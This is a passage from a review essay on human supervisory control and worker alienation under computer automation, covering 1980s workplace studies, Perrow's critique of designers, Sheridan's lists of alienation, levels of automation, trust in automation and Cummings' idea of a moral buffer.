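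Martin and colleagues applied the same two conditions to engineers. Engineers need to know the social effects of their work, but most technical universities did not require courses on the subject. They also need the authority to act on that knowledge, but an engineer who can improve a control room may have no say over where the company exports it. Martin and colleagues did not accept either problem as an excuse. They expected engineers to write human and social requirements into their designs, to work with the people a system would affect, and to consider refusing to work on projects with clear harms that people usually failed to take into account.

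## What studies of computerized workplaces found in the 1980s

While Sheridan and his colleagues described the possible effects of computer control, other researchers interviewed people who already worked with it. Workers in factories, banks and offices complained of most of the problems he feared. They also reported gains, such as relief from heavy labour and, for some, a more interesting job. The effects depended largely on whom managers allowed to plan and program.

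### The interviews

Shoshana Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, drew on fieldwork in several large organizations. She called work "computer-mediated" when people do it through a computer instead of directly. The people she describes include bill collectors at a chain of discount stores, newspaper typesetters and bank staff. She does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, so her quotations show the kinds of trouble people had but not how common it was.

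In *The Human Side of Robotics* (1983), Argote, Goodman and Schkade studied the arrival of the first robot at a nonunion metalworking plant with about 1,000 employees. The robot loaded and unloaded two milling machines, which someone had previously done by hand. They interviewed 37 workers in the department about two and a half months before the robot started, and 25 of them again about two and a half months afterwards. Only three people, one on each shift, operated the robot, and most of the others were judging a machine they had watched a colleague use.

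The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, published a broader study, *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, in 1984. Its researchers spent up to a day in each of seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut and three to eight days at each of three large companies, which made tractors, aircraft and cars. They interviewed 15 machinists and operators in the shops, 18 workers at the tractor company, 38 shop-floor employees at the aircraft company and 19 production workers at the car plant, along with managers, supervisors and union officials. Managers or unions picked many of these people, and OTA had sought companies that were ahead of others in using the technology, so the results are a poor guide to the average factory.

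### Skill

All the owners of the small shops said that numerical control let them manage with less skilled workers. One had bought the machines partly because he was tired of begging machinists to stay. Most of the skilled operators did not write programs, and they found the new machines duller than ordinary ones. One machinist in Connecticut made the same comparison to a chimpanzee that Braverman's operator had resented. Operators with only two or three years' experience complained less of boredom, perhaps because they had done less of the older work and so missed it less.

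Maintenance workers had nearly the opposite experience. Electricians at the tractor company said that finding a fault now took more skill than before, although the repair might only mean changing a circuit board. "This new technology is scary as hell, but I love it," one of them said. At the car plant, the men who repaired the welding equipment had also started to program the robots. The three robot operators whom Argote and colleagues interviewed no longer lifted metal bars. They had learned to program the robot and to set up three machines instead of two.

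David Buchanan and David Boddy found a similar split within one biscuit factory, described in *Advanced Technology and the Quality of Working Life* (1983). In the mixing room, a computer took over the recipe, and the doughman, whose job had been a baker's craft, became mainly a machine minder. Further along the line, a computer quickly told the ovensman the weight of the finished product. He still decided how to adjust the oven, and his job became more interesting. A case study of one factory can show that both results are possible, but not which is more common.

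Zuboff was more concerned with workers' understanding than with their dexterity. A typesetter who used to see each line of type as she made it now typed into a terminal and said, "I don't know where those letters go." A bank auditor no longer visited branches to talk to people and examine their books, because the figures came to his screen. He had to picture the system in his mind, and told Zuboff, "I may be auditing, but I don't feel like I'm auditing." A manager at a bank thought that new staff were more technical but understood banking less because they had never seen the manual procedures.

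Some workers described something close to what Sheridan called mystification, and some of them dealt with it by doing the work twice. One data analyst kept parallel records and repeated the computer's calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. This made her feel in control of the numbers, but it cancelled much of the computer's benefit.

The researchers recorded what workers and managers said about skill, but none of them tested it. Such accounts are better evidence of how a job felt than of what a person could still do. Bainbridge's prediction that operators would lose their manual skill during long periods of monitoring therefore remained untested.

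### Isolation

All three robot operators worked in the same place with the same people as before, but they reported fewer chances to talk. They had to concentrate on the robot, and one of them did not want colleagues to distract him. "I'm isolated now," he said. But the operators saw more of the engineers and maintenance staff, who were keen to make the plant's first robot a success. Argote and colleagues suspected that this goodwill might not last if the plant had more robots and the support staff were busier.

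In the commercial credit office of a bank, the computer reduced contact between employees, who now looked up information on a terminal instead of asking a supervisor or colleague. The designers had meant each workstation to feel like a professional's private place of business, but the employees told Zuboff they felt cut off.

Factory workers often had the reverse problem of depending on too many people. A machinist on a conventional machine could make a whole part alone. On a numerically controlled machine, he needed the programmer, the planners and the people who supplied the tools, and a delay by any of them stopped him. At the car plant, a worker who had once shared an operation with perhaps one other person now depended on as many as seven. But everyone on the line had to keep the same pace, so nobody could get more than a few minutes ahead, and the workers may have had no more company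 than before.

### Stress

The robot operators said they felt more pressure than before, because they were responsible for a new and expensive machine that management wanted kept running. They also felt they were competing with the robot, although they nominally controlled it. Before it arrived, people in the department had speculated about whether a quick operator could outpace it. By the second round of interviews they had given up the idea, because the robot did not stop for lunch.

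Even so, the operators were about as satisfied with most aspects of their jobs as before. They had volunteered, they enjoyed the attention, and the robot had taken over the tiring part of the work. Their colleagues grew less hopeful. The share who expected the robot to make accidents more likely rose from 11 percent before it started to 29 percent afterwards, while the share who expected it to make them less likely fell from 41 percent to 21 percent. Workers in a neighbouring department, who could only watch the robot, also became more worried about accidents and costs. Argote and colleagues did not collect the company's own records of accidents, output or costs, so the change may reflect either what the robot did or its novelty wearing off.

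OTA found the most severe strain among first-line supervisors at the car plant, who had to keep a chain of linked robots and conveyors running. In one area, turnover among these supervisors had reached 150 percent a year. The tractor company used a flexible manufacturing system, in which one computer controlled a group of machine tools and conveyors. Its operators alternated between boredom and pressure. They were less bored than people who ran single automatic machines, partly because more things went wrong.

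These accounts fit what Sheridan and his co-authors had written about jobs that combine great responsibility with very little to do. They fit even better with Robert Karasek's analysis of data on Swedish and American men, which OTA cites. Karasek found that heavy demands caused the most strain when people had little freedom to decide how to meet them. At every level of demand, people who could use their skills and make decisions reported fewer symptoms. If that is right, a supervisor of machines suffers more from being responsible for things he cannot change than from having too many decisions to make.

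Some of the stress may also have come from the changeover. *The Human Side of Robotics* covers less than three months of the robot's life, and the tractor company was still finding faults in its systems years after installing them. *How stressful is the automated shopfloor?* (1995) compared operators of computer-controlled machines and robots with operators of conventional machines after the technology had been given considerable time to settle. Automation no longer seemed to add stress overall, but the sources of stress differed, and operators of the automated machines suffered more from the amount of work and its psychological demands.

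### Control over the work

The bill collectors had lost most of their control. Before the computer, a collector kept cards on his own accounts, got to know the debtors, and learned how to persuade each one to pay. The new system distributed accounts at random and controlled when each one appeared on the screen. A manager told Zuboff that the designers had tried to put the brains of "Bill Smith" into the computer. Smith had run collections for thirty years and knew more about the work than anyone. He also believed that people no longer wanted to work, and the designers built that belief into the system along with his knowledge.

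The collectors responded by entering work they had not done. Managers then saw high productivity figures that did not match the monthly revenue. Typesetters at the newspaper enjoyed breakdowns and looked for ways to cause them. At one bank, twenty analysts received a system that could do their routine credit calculations, and after six months none of them had used it.

One office worker told Zuboff about something close to the disclaiming of responsibility that the Kyoto paper had warned of. Correcting a mistake took so much red tape that people let it go, hoping that bad information would persuade managers to give them back their old jobs. As Sheridan feared, the people best placed to catch errors left them uncorrected. But they did so deliberately, as a protest against the system, rather than because they had been lulled into trusting it.

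Close monitoring did not always provoke this kind of resistance. At the aircraft company, a control room above the shop floor showed whether each of 66 machines was running, stopped or working at less than 80 percent of its programmed speed. One machinist compared it to having a television camera looking over his shoulder, yet most operators seemed to accept it. The company had agreed with the union not to use the information to discipline anyone. At Volvo's plant in Kalmar, Sweden, workers objected to a computer that flashed a red light at them when it detected a quality fault. They wanted a foreman to tell them instead, because they could argue with a foreman.

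Workers at the plant with the robot said they had had no influence over whether it was brought in, where it was placed or who ran it. They thought they should have had only a little influence over whether it was brought in and who ran it, and were content to let others decide where to put it.

### Perrow on why designers leave operators so little

Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organizations at Yale, asked in *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982) why engineers kept designing such jobs. He wrote the report for the US Office of Naval Research, with support from the National Research Council committee on which Sheridan sat. He named Sheridan among the few people who had begun to study how operators form a mental picture of a system.

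He thought that engineers, like other employees, do what top management rewards. Their training and their employers lead them to favour equipment that is new, compact and cheap to build. Operators need familiar equipment, controls they can reach and tell apart, and information about the whole system. When these aims conflict, operators suffer fatigue, boredom, isolation and accidents, and the engineers probably never hear about it. After an accident, investigators tend to blame operator error rather than the design.

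Perrow's worst example was a naval steam plant. The Navy had doubled the steam pressure in about 100 ships. Six people ran each plant from stations spread over several decks. The noise was so loud that they wore ear protection and used one of the six as a messenger. Some valves had the wrong labels and others were behind hot pipes. There were 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. He also described an automated warehouse that the Navy was installing, where each operator would spend a whole shift alone on a lifting platform, following a computer's commands and unable to see or speak to anyone else.

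Designers of commercial aircraft did better. At Boeing, human factors specialists worked on the cockpits of the 757 and 767 from the start and consulted pilots. Even there, designers refused to believe that the knobs on a radio receiver were too stiff until a specialist measured the force needed to turn the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft. Perrow attributed the better treatment of pilots to their status and to a union that could afford to investigate crashes itself, neither of which nuclear plant operators or enlisted sailors had.

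In his view, low expectations of operators are also self-fulfilling. Engineers treat the operator as a stand-in for a robot they have not yet built, and managers arrange pay, supervision and the workplace to match. The operator copes by resisting or evading the system, which managers take as proof that they were right to trust the machine instead. The bill collectors fit this description well, because a system built on the belief that people did not want to work gave them a reason to pretend they had worked.

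Perrow admitted that much of this was conjecture and that he knew of no systematic evidence for his account of how organizations influence designers. He also concentrated on systems where designers seemed to have neglected operators. The factory interviews give his account some support. The tractor company's flexible manufacturing system clearly needed its operators to step in, but its designers had not properly allowed for this. But the managers interviewed were seldom as indifferent as the engineers Perrow described. Many wanted to take decisions off the shop floor because this made costs and delivery dates easier to predict and reduced their dependence on scarce machinists.

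For a remedy, Martin and his co-authors appealed largely to other engineers' sense of duty in their 1990 plenary paper at Tallinn. Perrow expected little from orders or appeals unless managers also changed what they rewarded, and he suggested that designers spend some time operating their own equipment.

### Similar technology under different management

Noble had already found that operators programmed their machines at Kongsberg, while General Electric locked the controls at Lynn. The Connecticut shops and the aircraft company allowed a comparison within the United States. Among their skilled machinists, only those who did some programming felt positive about numerical control. The comparison is imperfect because managers may have given the programming to people who already liked the machines. But several machinists who disliked their work asked for more training or a chance to program.

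At the car plant, robots had taken over hand welding amid showers of sparks, but OTA concluded that the job had become worse for many production workers. It blamed the layout, which placed the smaller assembly jobs one after another with little space to store parts between them. Managers kept even fewer parts there than the space allowed. Workers with a stock of finished parts can get ahead and take a short rest, but without one they must keep up with the line. Robots do not require small stocks, but management preferred to keep stocks small because it believed this made production steadier and improved quality.

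Zuboff's 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, is about this kind of choice. The Publishers Weekly review, *In Age of Smart Mach*, describes a five-year study of eight organizations, including a drug company, a Brazilian bank and a Bell telephone company. Burton-Jones writes in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that Zuboff argued information technology has two distinct powers. It can automate a task, carrying it out faster and more accurately than a person. It can also "informate", her word for recording data about the work that people can use to learn how to do it better.

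In a paper mill, workers who had judged pulp by its feel and smell had to learn to judge it from figures on a screen. The change made them apprehensive, but those who mastered the new method could understand the process better than their managers. At a mill called Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same costs and prices as management, and they used this information to make profitable changes.

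Managers whose authority rests on knowing more may find this threatening. According to Burton-Jones, she thought they would limit workers to the automated task, but the computer would go on collecting data, so managers would start using it to check up on people. Workers would then use the system to defend themselves, and its figures would become less accurate. The collectors' false entries described in the 1981 paper are a small example of this last step.

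The book was less gloomy than the working paper because it described something workers could gain as well as what they had lost, though without predicting that they would gain it. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) reported that Zuboff thought both outcomes probable, with closer scrutiny of workers more likely in the short term. Other researchers praised her theory more than they used it. Burton-Jones found that 186 articles in nine leading information systems journals had cited the book by 2011, 153 of them only in passing.

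These cases suggest that computer control does not alienate people by itself, since the ovensman and the machinists who programmed fared better than the doughman and the machinists who did not. It does, however, make it easier to separate planning from doing, and managers of the time often used it for that purpose. Better jobs were technically possible, but workers in the early 1980s could not count on getting them. OTA found managers seeking more control over the work at every company it studied, and it rarely found operators writing programs.

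Better management would not have removed every difficulty either. The auditor's work would have been abstract under any employer, and a long automatic cut leaves any machinist with little to do. Researchers in Manchester were developing software that would let an operator program a flexible manufacturing system by making the first batch of parts, much as record-playback had done for single machines. Sceptics pointed out that the operator would go back to watching after the first batch unless the parts changed often. One Connecticut machinist who wanted operators to learn programming seemed to expect the same, saying only that it "would help for a while".

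## Sheridan's full account of causes and remedies, from 1988 on

The factory workers interviewed in the early 1980s mostly tended one machine, or a few close together. Sheridan expected later supervisors to look after more machines from farther away, so he added to his list of worries.

Sheridan gave his full account of causes and remedies in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, which a journal reprinted in 2020. He mentions the July 1988 shooting down of a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf, so the text dates from then or later. Much of it concerns telerobots, machines that perform simple tasks on their own while a person elsewhere instructs and monitors them.

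### Telerobots and four dilemmas

A student in Sheridan's MIT laboratory worked on an early system of this kind in the late 1970s, intended for undersea repairs. To remove a nut from a bolt with a mechanical arm, the operator demonstrated once how to grip the nut and give it half a turn. The arm then pulled gently. If it met resistance, the nut was still on, and the arm gave it another half turn. After that one demonstration, the operator could remove any similar nut by pressing a button.

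Sheridan thought industrial robots were heading the same way. They had proved effective for medium-sized runs of work such as paint spraying and spot welding, but for small batches, teaching a robot each new job was expensive, and someone might have to stand by in case it went wrong. In the last stage of development he described, one person supervises several processes, each with its own computer.

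Sheridan believed that telerobots sharpened four old dilemmas. One is about who decides what counts as good performance. Engineers had been content to take a system's goals as given and measure how well the operator met them. When a computer does the routine work, the operator chooses the goals, so the engineers no longer have a fixed standard. Yet to recommend one option over another, the computer needs a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome. For example, if a refinery can run at a setting that yields more fuel or at one that causes less wear, a program cannot rank the two until someone decides how much wear an extra tonne of fuel is worth. Sheridan thought it difficult or impossible to get such criteria from supervisors, which made the new systems "essentially impossible to analyze and evaluate".

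Another dilemma is between reliability and creativity. Some engineers wanted to eliminate human error by applying to people the risk calculations they used for machine parts. Others wanted to tolerate some variation, because operators faced new problems on the job and had to experiment. Sheridan reported that many analysts of industrial accidents took the second view, believing that operators with more freedom to make small mistakes would have discovered what was going wrong in time to prevent the accident. He named no accident as an example, and in some plants a small experiment could itself be dangerous. But the argument is relevant to alienation, because an operator who is never allowed to experiment has little chance to learn how the machine behaves.

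The two IFAC groups that Sheridan polled in Budapest had disagreed about whether to model operators objectively or argue for their interests. He wanted to keep both aims and included them in his definition of productivity, which combined more output for the same resources with workers' feeling of being productive.

The remaining dilemma is between using the new technology and preventing alienation. Telerobots keep people out of dangerous places and extend their strength, speed and precision. But Sheridan thought their use at work was "likely to be alienating". He gave six meanings of alienation, and treated all of this as part of the question of how to retain human responsibility.

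### One person and six machines

This example of such a job uses invented numbers, because Sheridan did not work through a case. One person oversees six machines, each of which fails on average once in 60 hours and takes half an hour to repair. In a 40-hour week the machines run for a total of 240 hours, so the supervisor can expect about four faults and two hours of hands-on work. The machines need no help for the other 38 hours.

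If the faults occur at random, about 45 percent of eight-hour shifts will have none, and roughly one in five will have two or more. A machine will fail while another is being repaired only about once every six weeks. But this assumes that the faults are independent. If a dip in the power supply stopped all six machines, they would need three hours of repairs in total, and work on the last one would not start for two and a half hours. The refinery that Martin and colleagues described had this weakness because its units shared their energy supplies. They also saw that operators there coped easily on quiet nights but could have far too much to do during an upset, and that more automation tended to widen the difference.

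The supervisor also loses practice. Someone who used to run one of these machines by hand for 40 hours a week now gets two hours of practice a week, spread over different kinds of fault. A fault that makes up one in a hundred will occur about twice a year.

If engineers make the machines ten times as reliable, repairs will take an average of 12 minutes a week, and the rare fault will occur about once in five years. The employer might respond by giving the supervisor 60 machines instead of six. That would restore the two hours of weekly repairs, but each machine would need attention only once in 15 weeks, so the supervisor would hardly get to know any of them.

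All this describes the reduced job Bainbridge had in mind. A supervisor who also planned and programmed the work could fill many of the 38 hours, and would better understand what the machines were doing when one failed.

### From six meanings to twelve

Sheridan gave a longer list in *Automation*, the short paper that also set out the six functions of a supervisor. Hancock dates the paper to 1991 in *The Human Face of Technology*, a 2005 collection of presidential addresses to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Hancock explains that some speakers had revised their addresses from notes, so the exact wording may be later than the speech.

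The table groups the items of both lists by subject. The grouping is not Sheridan's.

| Subject | Six meanings, 1988 or soon after | Twelve items, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | No hands-on contact with the product | Separation from the task in space and time |
| Skill | Different functions, deskilling, loss of identity | Deskilling; technological illiteracy; erratic mental workload |
| Understanding | Mystification and anxiety | Mystification and misplaced trust |
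| Power and employment | Feeling dependent and inferior; feeling enslaved | Unemployment, actual or threatened; centralized management and loss of worker control; intimidation by the computer's power; feeling enslaved |
| Social contact | None | Desocialization |
| Responsibility | Abandonment of responsibility | Diffusion and abandonment of responsibility; feeling unproductive |

Distance matters partly because it takes away information. In a chapter on the research needed for work in space, Sheridan explains that operators of remote arms easily lose track of where the arms are and how fast they are moving. They see the arms through a camera, with little sense of depth and no peripheral vision. Separation in time, which only the longer list mentions, has a similar effect. A supervisor who programs a machine in the afternoon to make parts overnight cannot watch it carry out the instructions,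 and may find it harder to learn from the result or to feel that it was their doing.

Workers who are deskilled can lose part of their identity. Technological illiteracy is a separate problem, the lack of an ability that the new job requires. The same person can have both problems. For example, a machinist may be losing the feel for a cut while still unable to read the program that controls it. Erratic workload makes this worse, because the supervisor of the six machines has to use a fading skill when the workload is highest.

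Mystification was already among the six meanings, where it made the operator anxious. The 1991 notes pair it with misplaced trust. This change matters because a supervisor who does not understand a machine may be comfortable with it rather than nervous, and is then less likely to check it.

The longer list adds most on power and employment. The shorter one includes the operator's feelings of being inferior to the machine or enslaved by it, while the longer one adds unemployment and centralized management, which are decisions that employers make. If the six machines once had an operator each, five people have lost that work, and the one who remains knows how easily it happened. A computer that reports every stoppage to head office also lets managers there make decisions that were once made on the shop floor. These additions moved Sheridan some way towards Braverman, although he still said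 nothing about who owned the machines.

Desocialization is also new. In the example, it can follow from the staffing, because one person among six machines has nobody to talk to, even in a quiet, pleasant room.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people who share a task each feel less responsible for it. When one of the six machines ruins a batch, the supervisor can blame the programmer, the maintenance crew or the manufacturer, and each of them can blame the supervisor. The supervisor may also have trouble taking credit for successes, because the machines make nearly everything while he or she is not working with them. This is one way a person could come to feel unproductive even though the factory is productive.

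Sheridan (1992) devoted the last of the five chapters in *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control* to social implications. The book mostly describes three decades of experiments and equipment from his MIT laboratory. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides on supervisory control cite the book and extend the subject from the worker to society, covering privacy, smart weapons, robotic spies and the use of natural resources. The issues they attribute to Sheridan by name include retaining responsibility and accountability, operators' free will versus designers' constraints, and reliability versus creativity. He was evidently still working on the dilemmas he had set out a few years before.

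### Can one word cover all this?

The 1991 notes list twelve things that alienation "is". Some are conditions of a job, such as separation from the task or centralized management. Others are feelings, such as being enslaved or unproductive, and abandoning responsibility is an action. Sheridan did not say which he thought caused which. Distance and lack of practice may lead to mystification, then to misplaced trust, and then to giving up responsibility, but not always. The refinery operators who ignored the optimizing computer were mystified and still kept hold of their responsibility.

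The list also covers both workers who resent a machine because they feel enslaved by it and workers who may be content with a machine they are wrong to trust. A survey of job satisfaction would therefore miss some of the people Sheridan worried about most. Blauner had allowed for something like this when he called the typical industrial worker satisfied and self-estranged.

Seeman's five meanings of alienation match only part of Sheridan's list. Loss of control and the feeling of enslavement are forms of powerlessness, mystification is close to meaninglessness, and feeling unproductive is related to self-estrangement. Sheridan's desocialization is a loss of contact with other people, which differs from Seeman's isolation, a low regard for the goals that others prize. Sheridan lists nothing that corresponds to normlessness, and his diffusion of responsibility matches none of Seeman's meanings.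 He also leaves out the sale of labour, which Marx thought was at the root of alienation.

The earlier evidence suggests that the twelve things often do not rise and fall together, which makes a single word for them less useful. Shepard's refinery monitors did worse than craftsmen on powerlessness but slightly better on meaninglessness, and the robot operators in the metalworking plant felt isolated without being much less satisfied. Later researchers have also distinguished some of the twelve. In *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues simulated an energy network because control engineers no longer needed to sit in the same place, and they assessed psychological and social remoteness separately.

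Sheridan's list is therefore better as a checklist than as a definition. A designer can use it to find that a new control room solves the problem of mystification but still leaves the night operator working alone. Combining the items into a single alienation score would hide that difference.

### How far to let the machine go

Sheridan ended *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* by asking how far to let the telerobot go. He had been working on this question since the report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which describes ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

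He later shortened and rearranged the scale. Here are the six steps from the dilemmas paper beside the nine levels he gave pilots and air traffic controllers in 2014.

| What the computer does | Six steps | Nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the person does the whole task | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests several methods, ranks them or recommends one | Part of 2 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Acts if the person approves | 2 | 5 |
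| Acts unless the person objects in time | 3 | 6 |
| Acts and always reports | 4 | 7 |
| Acts and reports if the person asks | None | 8 |
| Acts and reports if it judges that the person should know | 5 | None |
| Acts and ignores the person | 6 | 9 |

The two rows about optional reports would feel different to a supervisor, although the machine may do exactly the same work in both. A supervisor who can ask for a report can always find out what happened, but one who hears only what the computer selects cannot know what is missing. By Sheridan's own account of mystification, the second arrangement is more alienating.

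The supervisor can also have less influence than the level allows. Suppose the six machines act unless the supervisor objects within a minute. While the supervisor spends half an hour repairing one of them, the other five can act without anyone considering an objection. During that time they are effectively at the next level up, where they act first and report afterwards.

A single scale cannot describe everything a system does. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an anonymous summary of their paper, explains that each function can have its own level. A control room might gather all its readings automatically and still leave every decision to the operator. The scale also leaves out how many machines a person supervises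 and who chose the level. The interviews of the 1980s suggest that it matters a good deal who plans and programs.

Sheridan's answer to how far automation should go varied with the task. A chart under his name in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides plots the degree of automation against the predictability of the task. Automation does best on fully predictable tasks, which would be drudgery for a person, while people do best on unpredictable ones. A machine that could handle unpredictable tasks alone would be the "ultimate robot". Supervisory control lies on the moving frontier between these extremes. The chart shows what machines can do well at a given time, but Sheridan needed other criteria to decide what they should be allowed to do.

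### Education, participation and limits

Sheridan first considered employing more skilled and better-educated workers, a solution he did not much like. He thought it might not be feasible economically, legally or ethically. It would also help the plant more than the existing workers, who would lose their jobs. He concluded that operators "are best served by education" and by taking part in decisions about whether to introduce such machines and how to use them.

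Education should help with technological illiteracy and mystification. The supervisor of the six machines could use the many quiet hours to practise handling rare faults on a simulator, and Bainbridge had already suggested something similar. A simulator can also be part of the working equipment. In his chapter on space, Sheridan proposed that operators try a command on a computer model, and repeat it until they are satisfied, before sending it to the real machine. This should make the machine less mystifying, because operators know more about what it will do next.

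But Sheridan himself came to stress the limits of education. In his 2014 article he advised pilots and controllers to learn the logic of their automation and to complain if they could not understand it at an operational level. Education cannot make up for a system with too many modes for a busy crew to follow. Nor does it reduce distance, bring back lost colleagues or protect anyone's job.

Participation can address some of those problems, because people decide on staffing, layout and who has the right to program. The operators at Kongsberg, who had a strong union, had done much better than those at Lynn. More recently, *Boundary Crossings* (2019) described collaborative robots, which are designed to work alongside people, in three car-production firms. The robots displaced some of what workers did and enhanced or expanded other parts, and the structure of each workplace affected the outcome.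 This fits Sheridan's view that how people use a machine matters as well as which machine they buy, but evidence from three firms cannot show how much participation contributed.

Sheridan did not say how much power the participants would have, including whether they could refuse a robot or would only be consulted about it. The five operators whom the six machines replace would presumably want to refuse. Workers may also want less say than he assumed. At the plant described in *The Human Side of Robotics*, they thought they should have only a little influence over whether to bring in the robot. Workers who agree to an arrangement will also eventually leave, and their successors will have had no part in the decision.

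In the 1991 notes, Sheridan added a firmer remedy. He wrote that automation "must be limited", and that the limits should depend on users' education, expectations, creativity and responsibility. By this standard, an employer might have to hold back even a capable system because its users could not understand it, or because it would leave them nothing to be responsible for.

The obvious way to apply such a limit is to stop at the step where the computer acts only with approval. Suppose that each of the six machines proposes an action every ten minutes. The supervisor then has 36 proposals an hour to consider, or one every 100 seconds, and 1,440 in a week. If all four weekly faults showed up as bad proposals, 359 out of 360 proposals would still be fine. The supervisor would be busy but may soon approve everything by habit, so the limit would require a person to approve each decision without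 doing much to ensure that the person had thought about it.

Experiments on intermediate levels of automation point to a related difficulty. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people worked on a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. In normal conditions, they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, however, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. A designer who wants both good normal performance and good recovery from failure therefore has to compromise.

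Some researchers would rather remove the supervisor's role than improve it. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019) sorts proposals for drivers of partly automated cars into six groups, starting with avoiding or reducing the role. Sheridan resisted this for most tasks. In his 1991 notes he held that people and automatic machines together were better than either alone, and that automation had not replaced people "and never will". That may be true of work as a whole without being true of every task. If a machine is reliable enough and a failure does little harm, the supervisor in the example might be better off doing something else and answering a call four times a week.

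Sheridan's own field lacked good ways to tell which remedy was working. He asked human factors specialists to find out how people picture the systems they use, to measure costs and benefits by people's own values as well as in money, and to record what people do all day instead of relying on what they say. He added that such recording had to preserve anonymity or be ethically defensible in some other way. Without that protection, a record of a worker's whole day would give managers the close surveillance that the machinists and bill collectors had resented.

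### Trust, from 1996 on

Sheridan's early essay had described users who trusted computers too little as well as too much. By 1996 he was putting more weight on the second danger. Cummings cites his warning that year against blissfully trusting a technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions. This warning differs from most of the complaints of the 1980s because a blissful user has nothing to complain about. The typesetters and bill collectors had known that something was wrong, and some had fought back.

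In the 1991 notes, Sheridan listed what makes a machine trustworthy: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, making its intentions clear, usefulness and the user's dependence on it. Most of these are qualities that any good designer would try to provide, but a machine that has them gives its supervisor fewer reasons to watch it closely. Neglect is therefore hard to prevent, because the qualities that relieve anxiety about a machine can also encourage people to neglect it. Dependence is different, since people may rely on a machine because they no longer have another way to do the job.

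Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. The refinery operators who ignored the optimizing computer were a case of disuse. Warning people only against trusting automation could make disuse more common.

In a review of Sheridan's textbook *Humans and Automation* (2002), also titled *Humans and Automation*, Andrew (2003) reports that the book's last part covers alienation, misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, and the loss of dignity when a person becomes a "button-pusher". In one of the book's cases, an expensive pilotless aircraft was lost because the operator on the ground was mistaken about which display mode was on the screen.

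The book also discusses when a person should be able to override a machine, and when a machine should override a person. Some aircraft already stopped their pilots from putting them into dangerous positions. Andrew gives two grounds for a person to take over from a machine, which are a malfunction and a situation in which no action can satisfy all the goals, so someone has to set priorities by human standards. The second ground recalls the dilemma about who decides what is good, and it gives the supervisor a reason to be there even when the machine is working perfectly.

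Sheridan also imagined machines supervising people outside work. He suggested that older drivers might use an automatic device to check their speed and their distance from other cars, and so judge whether they should still be driving. Andrew notes Sheridan's sympathy for people who lose self-esteem when they have to give up driving. Even a correct assessment might make the driver feel inferior to the device, a feeling included in Sheridan's list of six meanings.

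By 2014 Sheridan wanted clear guidelines from system developers on who has authority and who is responsible, as well as better-informed users. He pointed out that when hardware fails, investigators can usually detect the fault and blame the equipment or its maker. More often the situation is unclear because the weather is unusual, the software encounters a case its designers did not quite foresee, or the crew slightly misunderstands what information the automation has.

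Such a policy would have to deal with machines that change the division of labour by themselves. Sheridan distinguished adaptable automation, whose settings a person must change, from adaptive automation, which changes in response to measurements such as altitude or traffic density. On the day when everything fails, an adaptive system could help the supervisor of the six machines by taking over if the workload became too high. But it would need a quick and reliable measure of workload, and a rule for how long to wait, since it would be useless if it acted too late and would take the decision from the supervisor just when his or her judgment might matter if it acted too soon. Almost all automation in aviation at the time was adaptable, so pilots and controllers were still responsible for knowing which mode they had set.

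Sheridan's views on artificial intelligence changed less than the technology did. In the dilemmas paper he had written that AI researchers were already trying to encroach on planning, and that the last human role might be deciding what is good and what is not. He knew nobody who claimed that a computer could do that. In 1991 he listed AI for medical diagnosis and translation among the promises that had not come true. By 2016, when he was looking at self-driving cars, he had to take AI's capability more seriously, but he argued that no human driver would stay alert enough to take over in time if the automation failed. He also thought the cars' designers had neglected the eye contact and hand signals that drivers use with one another. His earlier lists, which were about people at work, had not included this small form of social contact.

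## Experiments and cases on distance and responsibility, 1996 to 2024

When Sheridan warned in 1996 about people who blissfully trust a technology and give up responsibility for their actions, he had little evidence to draw on. Psychologists were just beginning to run experiments in which a computer gave people wrong advice. Later researchers measured how much control people feel they have when a machine does part of a task, and re-examined the records of older obedience experiments.

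"Abandonment of responsibility" covers at least three claims that need different evidence. People who act through a machine may feel less responsible for the results, they may act less carefully, or there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what the machine does. For example, an operator can feel fully responsible for a machine and still miss its mistakes, and a court can blame an operator who felt no responsibility.

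### Cummings and the moral buffer

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, taught Sheridan's list of worries to MIT students in 2004 and added material on weapons. In her slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, she compares a nuclear power plant with military command and control. A plant shuts down automatically when something is abnormal, but a military operation is hard to stop. Plant staff stay for years and can practise for accidents on a simulator, while military crews change often and face an opponent who thinks. The slides also list four barriers to accountability, taken from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people share the work, software has bugs, people can easily blame the computer, and companies own programs without being liable for them.

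Two years later, Cummings developed this into an argument about design. Computers put distance between people and the effects of their actions. Some missiles, for example, can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. People also tend to treat a computer as an agent with a will of its own, especially if it acts without them and gives little feedback. Airline pilots ask of their automation, "What is it doing?" A user who is far from the results and regards the computer as a legitimate authority can shift some of the moral burden onto it. Cummings called an interface that allows this a moral buffer. She distinguished it from the psychologist Albert Bandura's "moral disengagement", the mental process by which people suspend their own moral standards to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is a feature of the equipment that makes this process easier.

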